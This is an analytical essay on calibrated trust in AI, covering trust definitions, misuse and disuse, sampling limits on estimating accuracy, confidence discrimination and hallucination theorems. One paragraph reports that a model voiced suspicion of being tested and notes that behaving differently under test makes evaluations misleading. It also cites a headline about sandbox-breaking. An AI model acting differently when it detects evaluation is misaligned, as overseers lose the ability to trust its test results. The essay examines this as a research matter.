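# Calibrated trust in AI systems and the limits of knowing when to rely on them

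## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Calibrated trust in an AI system usually means trust that matches how trustworthy the system is, so that people neither accept its mistakes nor reject its useful help. The term comes from research on automated machinery, and researchers and designers now apply it to anyone who uses AI. But advice to calibrate trust can mean several things, which require quite different abilities.

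Suppose someone writing a report on European railways asks an AI model 100 factual questions, such as when a line opened, how many passengers it carries or which company ran it in 1950. She can accept an answer and copy it into the report, check it against another source, or discard it. Checking takes perhaps ten minutes a question, so checking everything would take about two working days and defeat most of the purpose of asking a model. Of the 100 answers, 90 are right and 10 are wrong, but she knows neither number.

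### Definitions

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on how people work with automated machines, and its definition of trust is still one of the most cited in work on AI. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Both uncertainty and vulnerability are necessary. The railway writer would face no uncertainty if she already had the correct answers, and she would not be vulnerable to the model's mistakes if nobody were going to read the report. In either case, it would mean little to ask whether she trusts the model.

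Lee and See drew on an earlier definition, which they described as the most widely used, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). That paper, which is about colleagues and managers, defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. On this definition, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because there is no other party in the relationship. Whether an AI model counts as a "party" is disputed, and some philosophers hold that people can trust only people.

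Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make a person or system deserve trust. Mayer and colleagues sorted these into ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable). Lee and See used a parallel list for machines, made up of performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (whether its way of working suits the situation) and purpose (whether people are using it for what its designers intended). For the railway writer, performance is mostly how often the model gets railway facts right. Process would include whether it looks a figure up or reconstructs it from training.

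Ability also varies by task. Mayer and colleagues note that the question "Do you trust them?" must specify what they are being trusted to do. A model may deserve trust on opening dates but much less on passenger numbers.

Users cannot see a system's trustworthiness directly, and their impression of it can be wrong. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. A system can have either without the other. People judge competence and character from very little information, often automatically, and they do the same with machines. Even an apparently objective property such as accuracy looks different to different observers. On this view, developers can make a system safer and more reliable, but they cannot program trust into it, because trust depends on what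 people infer.

Reliance, or trusting behaviour, is acting on trust. Mayer and colleagues distinguished being willing to take a risk from taking it. The railway writer may think very highly of the model, but she takes no risk until she copies an answer into the report without checking it.

### From belief to behaviour

Researchers before 2004 had defined trust variously as an expectation, an intention or an act, which made their findings hard to compare. To resolve this, Lee and See borrowed a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs inform attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

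The railway case fits the chain. The writer has seen the model get a dozen opening dates right, so she believes it is good at dates. She forms the attitude that the model will help her with this report from that belief and whatever feeling comes with it. She then intends to use its dates without looking them up. Finally, she copies them into the report.

Trust does not automatically lead to reliance. Lee and See noted that operators may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do. The writer would check even answers she trusts completely if her editor insisted on a published source for every date. She might also copy in answers she doubts if she had only an hour left before the deadline.

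These cases explain why Lee and See defined trust as an attitude. If trust were simply the act of copying, the hurried writer would count as trusting and the writer with the strict editor as distrustful, and both descriptions would be wrong. Treating trust as an attitude makes it one cause of reliance among several, so researchers can try to separate its effect from that of time pressure or workload.

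The 1995 definition centers on willingness, which comes one step later in the chain and which Lee and See grouped with intentions. The difference is small for most purposes, since both definitions separate trust from the act. Mayer and colleagues also proposed that a person compares their trust in the other party with the risk they perceive in the situation, and acts only if the trust is greater. Perceived risk includes the stakes and other circumstances but not the other party's qualities, which trust already takes into account. So the writer can trust the model equally on two passenger figures, but accept the one that goes in a footnote and check the one that opens her summary.

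Belief and attitude are harder to distinguish. Questionnaires about trust in AI often ask both whether people trust a system and whether it is reliable. Everett and colleagues doubt that researchers can fully separate the two, or even that they should. Still, ratings of a system's ability are not perfectly correlated with ratings of trust in it, and people also differ in how readily they trust in general.

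### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the usual names for two ways reliance can go wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation.

Lee and See's example of misuse is the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna separated about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. Without satellite data, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from speed and compass heading without correcting for wind or current. It chirped for one second and showed "DR" and "SOL" on a small display. The autopilot did not detect the change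 and kept steering by the estimated position.

The crew's safeguards all relied on the same data they were meant to check. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour using coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart always matched the screen. An alarm for bad position data did not sound because it compared the receiver's estimate with another based on the same speed and compass readings. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, gave the correct position at the site of the grounding, and regular comparison with it would have exposed the error. The ship sailed on for about 34 hours (Lee and See give 24) and ran aground 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

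The Board thought the officers may have seen no need for a second source of position because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. It named their overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with inadequate training, flaws in the design of the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act on several warning signs. The case is a fair example of misuse, but trust explains only part of it, because the equipment's failure was also hard to notice.

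Lee and See illustrated disuse with paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Their source was Shoshana Zuboff's book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), for which she interviewed workers at three paper mills and several other companies. Operators who had checked the pulp directly now had to watch a screen. According to one review of the book, *I wouldn't bank on IT*, they wondered what the symbols really meant and what pressing a button really did.

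Not all workers rejected the machine. Merle Rubin's review in The Christian Science Monitor, *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, described some who depended on a computer they did not trust, and others who relied on it so completely that they missed problems on the floor unless the screen showed them. The same kind of change thus led to opposite failures. The first group relied on the computer without trusting it, which is possible if trust is defined as an attitude but not if it is defined as behaviour.

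False alarms are a more common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley traced many of them to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and the alarm goes off by mistake in 1% of the hours without a fault. Operators will then hear roughly ten false alarms for every real one, and will probably stop rushing to check.

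In the railway case, disuse would mean the writer going back to the library for all 100 answers, or discarding good ones because she is suspicious of AI in general. Misuse is harder to identify. If she accepts the model's answers and one wrong date gets into the report, whether she has misused it depends on what calibrated trust requires of her.

### From machine operators to AI users

If too much trust and too little can both do harm, raising trust cannot be the whole aim. Lee and See credited the idea of calibrating trust partly to a 1987 paper by Bonnie Muir, who studied people's trust in machines. The engineer Thomas Sheridan had already suggested in 1975 that trust might mediate people's relationships with automation much as it does their relationships with each other. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) summarises the practical advice Muir drew from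 this idea. She recommended that designers improve users' perception of how trustworthy a machine is, give them explicit criteria for judging it, help them decide which functions to hand over, and correct their trust where it is poorly calibrated.

This research was about operators who supervised an automatic process and could take over by hand. In one later experiment, participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant while researchers tracked how their trust changed.

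As computers spread beyond specialised workplaces, researchers on everyday technology at first wanted to increase trust, because it encouraged people to adopt new products. Beltrão and colleagues argue that systems are now so widespread, autonomous and opaque that excessive trust has also become a problem, and that the field should turn to calibration. In their surveys, 938 people watched a short video about face recognition, used either by police or for payments, and then described their trust in it. The team suggests treating "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. That may be sensible, but the respondents were judging a hypothetical system from a video. The surveys did not measure how well any such system works, so they cannot establish whether complete trust in it would be misplaced.

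The railway writer also differs from Muir's operators, who watch one process and decide when to take over. The writer gets 100 separate answers on varied matters, each right or wrong on its own, and may never use the model for this kind of work again.

### Three readings of "calibrated trust"

On the rate reading, the writer has calibrated trust if she correctly estimates how often the model is right on questions of this kind. On the case-by-case reading, she has it if she knows which answers she can rely on. On the responsive reading, she has it if her trust changes with the evidence about the model's trustworthiness, even if her level of trust is never exactly right.

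If she says "about 90 of these are correct", she meets the rate reading even if she doesn't know which ten are wrong. To meet the case-by-case reading, she would have to pick out those ten.

Now suppose that she starts out too confident and expects 98 correct answers. She checks 20, finds three errors, all in passenger figures, and lowers her estimate to 85. After that, she looks up passenger figures before using them. Her estimate is now five too low, and she cannot identify the other seven wrong answers, so she fails the rate and case-by-case readings but does well on the responsive one. Suppose a colleague has read that AI models get nine facts in ten right and would keep that figure whatever the checks showed. He meets the rate reading, but only by luck, and he fails the responsive one.

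Older work contains similar ideas. Lee and See's temporal specificity, which is trust that follows moment-to-moment changes in what a machine can do, comes closest to the case-by-case reading, though following those changes still falls short of judging every output. The 1995 model has a feedback loop that resembles the responsive reading. The person thinks better of the other party when a risk turns out well and worse of them when it turns out badly.

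Whether the officers of the Royal Majesty had calibrated trust in the GPS depends on the reading. Their confidence in it matched its record of three and a half years, but they did not know that its position was false on this voyage. They also had evidence they could have responded to. The display showed the letters "DR" and "SOL", and a buoy that should have marked the shipping lane never came into view. The lookouts reported high red lights to port, which ships in the lane do not normally see, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports and kept to the course on the screen.

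## Calibrated trust as a match between trust and trustworthiness

Much of the writing on calibrated trust starts from a simple definition, in which a person's trust in a system is calibrated when it equals the system's trustworthiness. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is undertrust.

The same person can trust a system too much in one setting and too little in another. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues therefore define the match between trust and trustworthiness for a particular user, system and scenario in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (2024). A driver's trust in automatic lane-keeping might match its abilities on a dry motorway but exceed them in snow. They consider trust in a system calibrated without qualification only when it is calibrated for every user in every scenario, which no widely used system is likely to achieve.

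Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 65 papers from 2012 to mid-2022 and found similar ideas under several names, including appropriate, warranted and justified trust. Some of the definitions do not fit together. One paper, for instance, equated appropriate trust with the share of tasks on which people followed a model when it was right and ignored it when it was wrong, which is a measure of behaviour. The reviewers' own definition is an equation. Trust is appropriate if and only if

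*T*(person, system) = *TW*(system)

A person's trust is based on their beliefs about how trustworthy a system is, and it is appropriate when it matches how trustworthy the system actually is. Mehrotra and colleagues call trust "calibrated" only when someone reaches that match by correcting earlier overtrust or undertrust, so a good first guess can be appropriate without any calibration. Other authors often use "appropriate trust" and "calibrated trust" interchangeably.

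### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See had already drawn the definition as a graph, with the system's capability, which they equate with its trustworthiness, on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. The region above the diagonal is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and the region below it is what Lee and See call distrust, which can lead to disuse. "Undertrust" is a clearer name for the lower region, because some psychologists use "distrust" for an active expectation of harm that can exist alongside trust.

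Trust can fall on the diagonal even when the judgment behind it is poor, so they added two further measures. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an office has three AI models that get 60%, 80% and 95% of answers right, and an employee expects 78%, 80% and 82% from them. She is exactly right about the middle one, but her trust varies by only four points while their capability varies by 35, so she barely distinguishes a model that errs twice in five answers from one that errs once in 20.

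Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of a system or a particular time. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function according to how well it works. With low functional specificity, she has one level of trust for the whole system. Temporal specificity, which the Royal Majesty's officers lacked, is how closely trust follows changes in the system's trustworthiness over time.

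Lee and See thought that people need good calibration, high resolution and high specificity together to avoid misuse and disuse. Mehrotra and colleagues' equation includes only calibration, the match between trust and trustworthiness.

### What the definition gets right

Trust can be calibrated to a poor system as well as to a good one. If a model gets half its answers wrong, a user who expects that error rate has calibrated trust, even if she trusts the model very little. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) argues that developers should want users to distrust a model for tasks it cannot do, and that an explanation that leads to this distrust has succeeded.

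The definition also separates overtrust from a general readiness to trust. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured how complacent people were about automation, then had them watch for its failures. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the more complacent people caught 53.4% of the failures and the less complacent caught 18.7%. Judging overtrust by how trusting the participants were would therefore have singled out the group that caught more failures.

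If people trust a system more than it deserves, its developers can either correct that impression or improve the system. Both bring trust and trustworthiness closer together, though improving the system is usually better for the user.

The difficulties begin when somebody tries to work out whether the two sides are equal.

### Two scores without a common scale

A level of trust can equal a level of trustworthiness only if both are measured in the same unit. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and trustworthiness with tests, so 0.7 on one scale may not mean the same as 0.7 on the other.

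Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, faced this problem when they built a chatbot that tracked the match between trust and trustworthiness during use. Fifteen participants worked on hiring, financial or legal tasks, and the software recorded 144 steps. At each step, it subtracted a machine score from a human score, both between 0 and 1. If the difference passed a set threshold, it reported "over-trust" or "under-trust" and could show a warning.

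The machine score began at 0.925, the underlying model's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It then changed when an observer recorded something good or bad about the system and rated how serious it was. The researchers chose the size of these changes during piloting to make the scores behave plausibly. The human score began as an average of questionnaire answers, which the software converted from a scale of 1 to 7. During the session, about 85% of the human score's weight came from whether the participant accepted each response and the rest came from ratings, so what the software called trust was mostly reliance.

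The software labelled all 15 sessions "under-trust" at the start, before anyone had exchanged a word with the chatbot. Participants' scores started between 0.540 and 0.746, with an average of 0.658. An answer of 5 out of 7 converts to 0.67, and participants would have needed to average above 6 to avoid the label. Yet they were fairly well disposed to the chatbot, averaging 5.0 out of 7 on intention to trust it. The questionnaire even counted worries about privacy as points towards trust, because the researchers had not reversed the scoring of those items. Ding and colleagues concluded that the software had itself imposed the state it reported. The label mattered because the standard warning for under-trust told participants that the system performs well in general and that they could rely on it.

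In one legal session, the researchers then secretly introduced a flaw. The machine score fell from 0.925 to 0.730 while the participant's stayed at 0.658, so the gap shrank from 0.267 to 0.072. By this measure, her calibration improved because the chatbot got worse. Such an improvement can be real if someone trusted the system too little to begin with, but here the starting gap came from the choice of scales, so the improvement means very little.

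The thresholds failed in a similar way. Ding and colleagues set the lowest threshold, 0.06, for legal tasks because they considered those the riskiest. They set 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring. The software should therefore have been quickest to react in the legal sessions. But the legal gaps happened to be smaller, and a gap of 0.07 did not mean the same thing in each setting. As a result, the gap passed the threshold in 64% of legal steps, compared with 69% in hiring and 82% in finance.

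The study provides little evidence about users because it had 15 participants and the researchers decided when to intervene, and Ding and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The study provides better evidence about subtracting one score from the other, a comparison they acknowledge nobody has validated. They propose fixes that include basing the machine's initial score on evidence about the task at hand, or withholding a verdict until there is enough evidence, and recording what produced each score.

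A person's trust may not be a single quantity. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) had 1,485 people observe trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rate them on the field's most widely used trust questionnaire, which has seven positive items and five negative ones. The answers fit separate scales for trust and distrust acceptably, but did not fit a single scale running from one to the other. Some researchers reverse-score the negative items and average all 12, while others report two scores. The first method gives a single position on Lee and See's vertical axis, but it merges two attitudes that may vary independently.

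A good reply to all this is to express trust and trustworthiness as probabilities of the same event. One definition in Mehrotra and colleagues' collection calls trust appropriate when a person's estimate of how likely a system is to meet a stated expectation equals the actual likelihood. The railway writer's case already has this form. She expects 85 right answers in 100 and the model gives 90, so the gap is five answers, with no need to convert a feeling into a number. Ding and colleagues also interpret their scores as probabilities, but they did not obtain them by counting successes.

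This repair restricts the definition to beliefs about how often something happens. It leaves out the rest of the attitude, such as how comfortable the writer feels depending on the model. For that part, researchers can still ask whether people trust better systems more, which requires only ranking trust and system quality, not measuring both in a common unit.

### One number for many abilities

An estimate of a model's accuracy can be correct overall but wrong for each type of task. Suppose the railway writer asks 70 questions about dates and companies and 30 about passenger numbers. The model gets 69 of the first group right and 21 of the second, or 90 out of 100. If she expects 90% accuracy on both, she is right about the overall rate, but she trusts the model far too much on passenger numbers, where its accuracy is only 70%, and somewhat too little on dates and companies, where it is about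 99%.

Trust can be matched to trustworthiness separately for each of a system's functions. Lee and See called this functional specificity, and it was part of their account from the start. Liebherr and colleagues get the same result by tying the match to a scenario. Jacovi and Miller get it by treating trust as a belief that a system will keep to a particular "contract", meaning any stated expectation of what it will do. A writer can then hold a model to one contract on dates and another on passenger numbers, and ask whether trust matches trustworthiness for each.

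She could divide the questions more finely, separating passenger numbers by country and then by decade. Each division makes the estimate more useful but leaves fewer answers to base it on. If every group held a single answer, matching trust to trustworthiness would require her to know which answers were right, which is much harder than estimating a rate.

Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust, which concerns whether a system works reliably and accurately, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. A system can be highly capable but deceptive, or designed with good intentions but unreliable. People also weigh the two differently depending on the system. In a preprint on 20 AI systems that Everett and colleagues cite, performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust in Google Maps, while morality was the stronger indicator for autonomous killer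 drones. If someone thinks a drone would hit its targets but should never fly, averaging those judgments into a single trust score would obscure both.

A defender of matching can again ask for separate contracts. Jacovi and Miller suggest taking them from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which include privacy and non-discrimination as well as accuracy. Developers can test some of these, for example by checking whether a model performs equally well for people of different races. But Jacovi and Miller point out that fairness has several formal measures, each capturing only one aspect of it, and that no system can satisfy them all. A lender's model may therefore be fair by one measure and unfair by another, with no single level of fairness for an applicant's trust to match.

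Sincerity is harder still, because people judge whether a chatbot is sincere, but it is disputed whether a chatbot has anything that could make that judgment correct. Everett and colleagues nonetheless say that people should trust an AI system to the degree that it is trustworthy. That seems reasonable as a general direction. It can also be exact for performance on a stated task, but for moral conduct it may mean little more than trusting better-behaved systems more.

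### Right by luck

Trust can match trustworthiness by luck, as it did for the colleague who had read that AI models get nine facts in ten right. Suppose a second writer has never checked the model's answers but expects 90 in 100 to be right because the company's website looks expensive.

Jacovi and Miller would call his trust unwarranted. They consider trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and they test this by asking whether the trust would change if the system's ability changed. If the company quietly switched to a model that got 60 answers right, without changing the website, he would still expect 90. The first writer has been checking answers, so she would soon find more mistakes and lower her estimate.

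The website is some evidence of the model's quality. Good design and a good model often go together because a company with a large budget can pay for both. But improving the design does not improve the answers. Jacovi and Miller cite work by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

A fair reply is that the definition concerns the level of a person's trust, however they reached it. While the match lasts, the second writer expects mistakes about as often as they occur. Mehrotra and colleagues accept this consequence. They say that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, and their example is also a well-designed website, that of an online shop. I see nothing wrong in principle with this reply as a judgment of one person at one moment, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to calibrate their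 trust, because they can't plan to match it by luck.

The match also lasts only until the model changes. Adding the causal condition to the definition deals with this, but almost anyone's trust would meet the condition as Jacovi and Miller word it. They call trust warranted if changing the system's capability could in theory change the trust. Even the second writer would presumably lose faith in a model that answered every question with gibberish, however good its website looked. Jacovi and Miller also propose a more demanding experiment, in which researchers measure people's trust, make the model worse or better (or replace it with one that is always right), and measure again. The size of the change shows how far the trust was warranted.

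The causal condition is also not enough without the match. A person might always expect ten more right answers in 100 than a model will give. Her trust is warranted because it rises and falls with the model's ability, but it is never calibrated.

The CRiDiT sessions included something close to this experiment. The researchers recorded 25 occasions when the machine side got worse, and the human score did not change on 16 of them. Among participants without financial expertise who did the financial tasks, it rose slightly on average. The score is a crude measure because it is based mainly on whether participants accepted or rejected answers. But they may also not have noticed a flaw in one response, and users can hardly adjust their trust to changes they don't notice.

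### What a sample can show

Most people who use an AI model cannot inspect how it works and have to judge it by its results. Jacovi and Miller compare this with trusting a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. But that history is only a sample, and a small sample is surprisingly weak evidence of how often a doctor or a model is right.

Suppose a user checks 20 of a model's answers and finds 19 right. The natural estimate of its accuracy is 95%. But a model that is right 75% of the time would get at least 19 out of 20 right about 2.4% of the time, and a model that is right 99.9% of the time would make at least one mistake in 20 answers about 2% of the time. The standard 95% confidence interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, therefore runs from about 75% to 99.9%. The model's error rate could be anywhere from about one in 1,000 to one in four.

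The railway writer found that 17 of 20 answers were right, which is consistent with an accuracy anywhere from about 62% to 97%. To estimate an accuracy near 90% to within three percentage points, she would have to check nearly 400 answers. At ten minutes each, that would take about 64 hours, and she has only 100 questions.

A perfect record also leaves room for doubt. If a system fails once in 100 uses on average, the chance of 300 uses in a row without a failure is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So after 300 faultless uses, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A writer looking up opening dates can accept that rate, but a hospital calculating drug doses probably can't. Lowering the upper limit to one failure in 10,000 would take about 30,000 faultless uses.

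These calculations also assume that the cases someone has checked resemble the ones still to come. The Royal Majesty's officers could learn little from the GPS's past record about how it would behave with its antenna disconnected. Jacovi and Miller list further conditions, including that the answers used for checking are correct and that the measure of success reflects what the user wants. On problems where nobody knows the right answer, it may be impossible to count how often the system is right.

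Developers can run far more tests than any user, so their intervals are narrower, but they are still estimating behaviour in use from behaviour in tests, and the two can differ. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of the company's new model for approved organisations in fields such as cybersecurity and biomedical research. Compared with other recent Claude models, it more often voiced suspicion during testing that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). If a model acts differently when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind will only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves when tested.

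Defenders of matching can answer that a definition does not have to come with a way of checking it. A person has an exact height even if every tape measure is slightly off. Matching can also serve as a standard in experiments, where researchers can build a system that errs on exactly 20% of cases and compare participants' estimates with that figure.

A user outside the laboratory has no such figure. After seeing 19 right answers in 20, she could fairly estimate that the system is right between 75% and 99.9% of the time, but a range cannot equal a single rate. If the range still counts as calibrated trust, then the test is whether her trust fits her evidence. If it does not count, she cannot tell whether her trust is calibrated.

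### Repair or replacement

The definition needs revising because trust and trustworthiness lack a common scale, tasks differ, and the two can match by luck. Under the revised definition, a person's trust is calibrated for a given task when her estimate of the system's success rate equals the actual rate and depends on it. This adds a causal condition to the rate reading. The revised definition covers much less than the original, since it leaves out feelings and most of moral trust, but researchers can use it wherever they know the true rate.

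Because of the sampling problem, the equation between trust and trustworthiness needs replacing, at least in advice to users. Rewording it will not give the railway writer more answers to check or help her predict how the next model will behave. Advice to keep her trust in line with the evidence she has, as that evidence changes, is more useful to her because she cannot knowingly match her trust to a number that she, and often the developer, can only estimate.

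## Why a reliable rate does not show which answers are right

Keeping trust in line with the evidence may sound like a poor substitute for what most users want, which is to know whether the answer in front of them is right. The case-by-case reading makes that knowledge the test of calibrated trust. The main argument against it has two premises about what people can know and one about what a standard is for:

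1. On the case-by-case reading, a person has calibrated trust only if she can tell a system's right outputs from its wrong ones before she relies on them.
2. For many outputs, neither the user nor the system has information that separates the right ones from the wrong ones.
3. So nobody can meet the case-by-case standard for those outputs.
4. A standard that nobody can meet cannot define good trust.
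5. So the case-by-case reading does not define good trust.

The railway writer could find out which answers are right by looking up all 100, but then she would be relying on her other sources and would save no time.

The argument defeats only the case-by-case reading, because neither the rate reading nor the responsive reading requires the writer to vouch for any single answer. Similarly, a life insurer can forecast quite closely how many of its 100,000 customers will die next year without knowing which ones.

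### A hundred answers, twenty of them wrong

Suppose the writer switches to a weaker model, which gets 80 of her 100 answers right and marks every one "80% confident". These notes are perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. But the wrong answers have the same note as the right ones, so the notes don't show her which are wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who always predicts the yearly average chance of rain. Those forecasts are also calibrated, but they can't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

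To find errors, the writer needs discrimination, which is how well a confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a third model also gets 80 answers right but marks half of its answers "confident" and half "unsure":

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 48 | 2 | 96% |
| Unsure | 32 | 18 | 64% |
| All answers | 80 | 20 | 80% |

If the marks are "96%" and "64%", this model is also perfectly calibrated. Calibration therefore does not distinguish the two models, although only one helps the writer know where to look for mistakes.

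If she accepts only the confident answers, two errors still get into her report, and she doesn't know which two. She also discards 32 right answers, 40% of the right answers she had. If both kinds of mistake count equally, her filter does worse than accepting everything. Accepting everything handles 80 answers correctly and 20 incorrectly, while her filter handles 66 correctly (48 right answers accepted and 18 wrong ones discarded) and 34 incorrectly. The filter does worse because even an unsure answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

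The marks are still useful, because looking up the 50 unsure answers lets her find 18 of the 20 errors in half the time a full check would take. But she has to check those answers to learn which are wrong, and the other two errors remain among the answers she had most reason to accept.

### The discrimination gap

Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 if the scores do no better than chance.

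The model with two marks has an AUROC of 0.75. Pairing each of its 80 right answers with each of its 20 wrong ones gives 1,600 pairs. The right answer ranks higher in 864 of these pairs and ties in 672. Counting each tie as half makes 1,200, or three quarters of the total.

Real systems have similar scores. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. One method, which samples several answers to a question and measures how much their meanings differ, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 scored at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. Both models are now old, so the figures are better evidence about the methods of the past few years than about the best systems of late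 2026.

Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for the right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble published results, then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. Any remaining difficulty in finding errors therefore came from the overlap. The AUROC was 0.71. Withholding the least confident answers until the error rate fell from 25% to 5% also discarded 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. It fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which no method the researchers knew of had reached on questions that depend on knowledge.

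The 5% is a share of all the questions, including those the system declines to answer, so it understates the error rate among the answers the user sees. For every 100 questions, she would receive 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 12% of the answers she saw would be wrong. With the score distributions used in the simulation, reducing that figure to 5% would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers. These numbers depend on the starting error rate and the shape of the distributions, and a real system could do better or worse with the same AUROC.

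The simulation shows what is lost when discrimination is weak, but it cannot show that discrimination must stay weak. Yona and colleagues present that claim as a conjecture. They argue that models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at distinguishing what they know from what they don't. They think models may be fundamentally unable to separate truths from errors perfectly.

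Yona and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence that a model's errors are hard to detect. Researchers have trained classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, but probes often generalise poorly to new kinds of statement. Models also make some errors with high internal confidence, giving the same wrong answer each time, so sampling more answers does not expose them. In another study, models trained to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules did not extend the habit to factual errors. Yona and colleagues infer that a model cannot report an error that it does not represent internally.

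On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, most leading models answered nearly everything and made many mistakes, while those that declined more questions also gave fewer right answers. No model came close to answering every question it could get right and declining the rest. These results would be expected if the conjecture were true, but also if developers had put little effort into teaching models when to decline.

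### What the hallucination theorems prove

Separate work by Kalai and Vempala on hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce, includes a proof that may seem to settle the matter. They considered a model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. To make the model's task easier than it is in reality, they assumed that the training text contains no false statements, that each document states at most one fact, and that the world never changes.

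The facts in question are arbitrary, which means that nobody could work out an unseen one from those already seen. What a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary in this sense, but the answer to a sum is not. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and Vempala proved that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

*hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once in training − miscalibration − two small terms*

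Facts that appear only once in the training text matter because Alan Turing devised a way to use them to estimate how much a sample has missed. Suppose the text mentions the opening dates of branch lines 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern lines that come up only once. Then about 20% of any further mentions will probably concern lines that have not come up at all. If a model's output has the same make-up as ordinary text, about 20% of its statements about opening dates must concern such lines too. The training text doesn't give those dates, and almost any date the model could produce is wrong, so nearly all of those statements will be false.

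"Calibration" here means that the model produces statements about as often as they occur in natural text, whether or not it attaches confidence to them. This differs from its meaning in the 100-answer example. The first small term shrinks as the ratio of possible falsehoods to facts grows, and the second shrinks as the training data grows. The proof also assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others.

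The theorem also defines facts in an unusual way. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the body of text the training data comes from. A model trained on Wikipedia would then be hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". They did this by turning a language model into a classifier. If the model gives a statement a probability above a certain threshold, the classifier labels it valid, and otherwise it labels it an error. They then imagined testing the classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and proved that

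*generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration*

For example, if someone's birthday is missing from the training data, a classifier can only guess whether a given date is valid, so it is wrong about half the time. The second term is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so a well-calibrated model will be wrong almost every time it states such a birthday. Under the same assumptions as before, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of all birthday facts.

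These theorems do not make hallucinations inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and Vempala say so explicitly, and Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". The theorem allows this because the system's output does not resemble ordinary text, which makes its miscalibration large. Developers move real models some way in this direction after pretraining. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before that later training and less so afterwards. Yona and colleagues cite the 2023 theorem as part of a theoretical limit on eliminating hallucinations, but it constrains only models that remain calibrated in this special sense.

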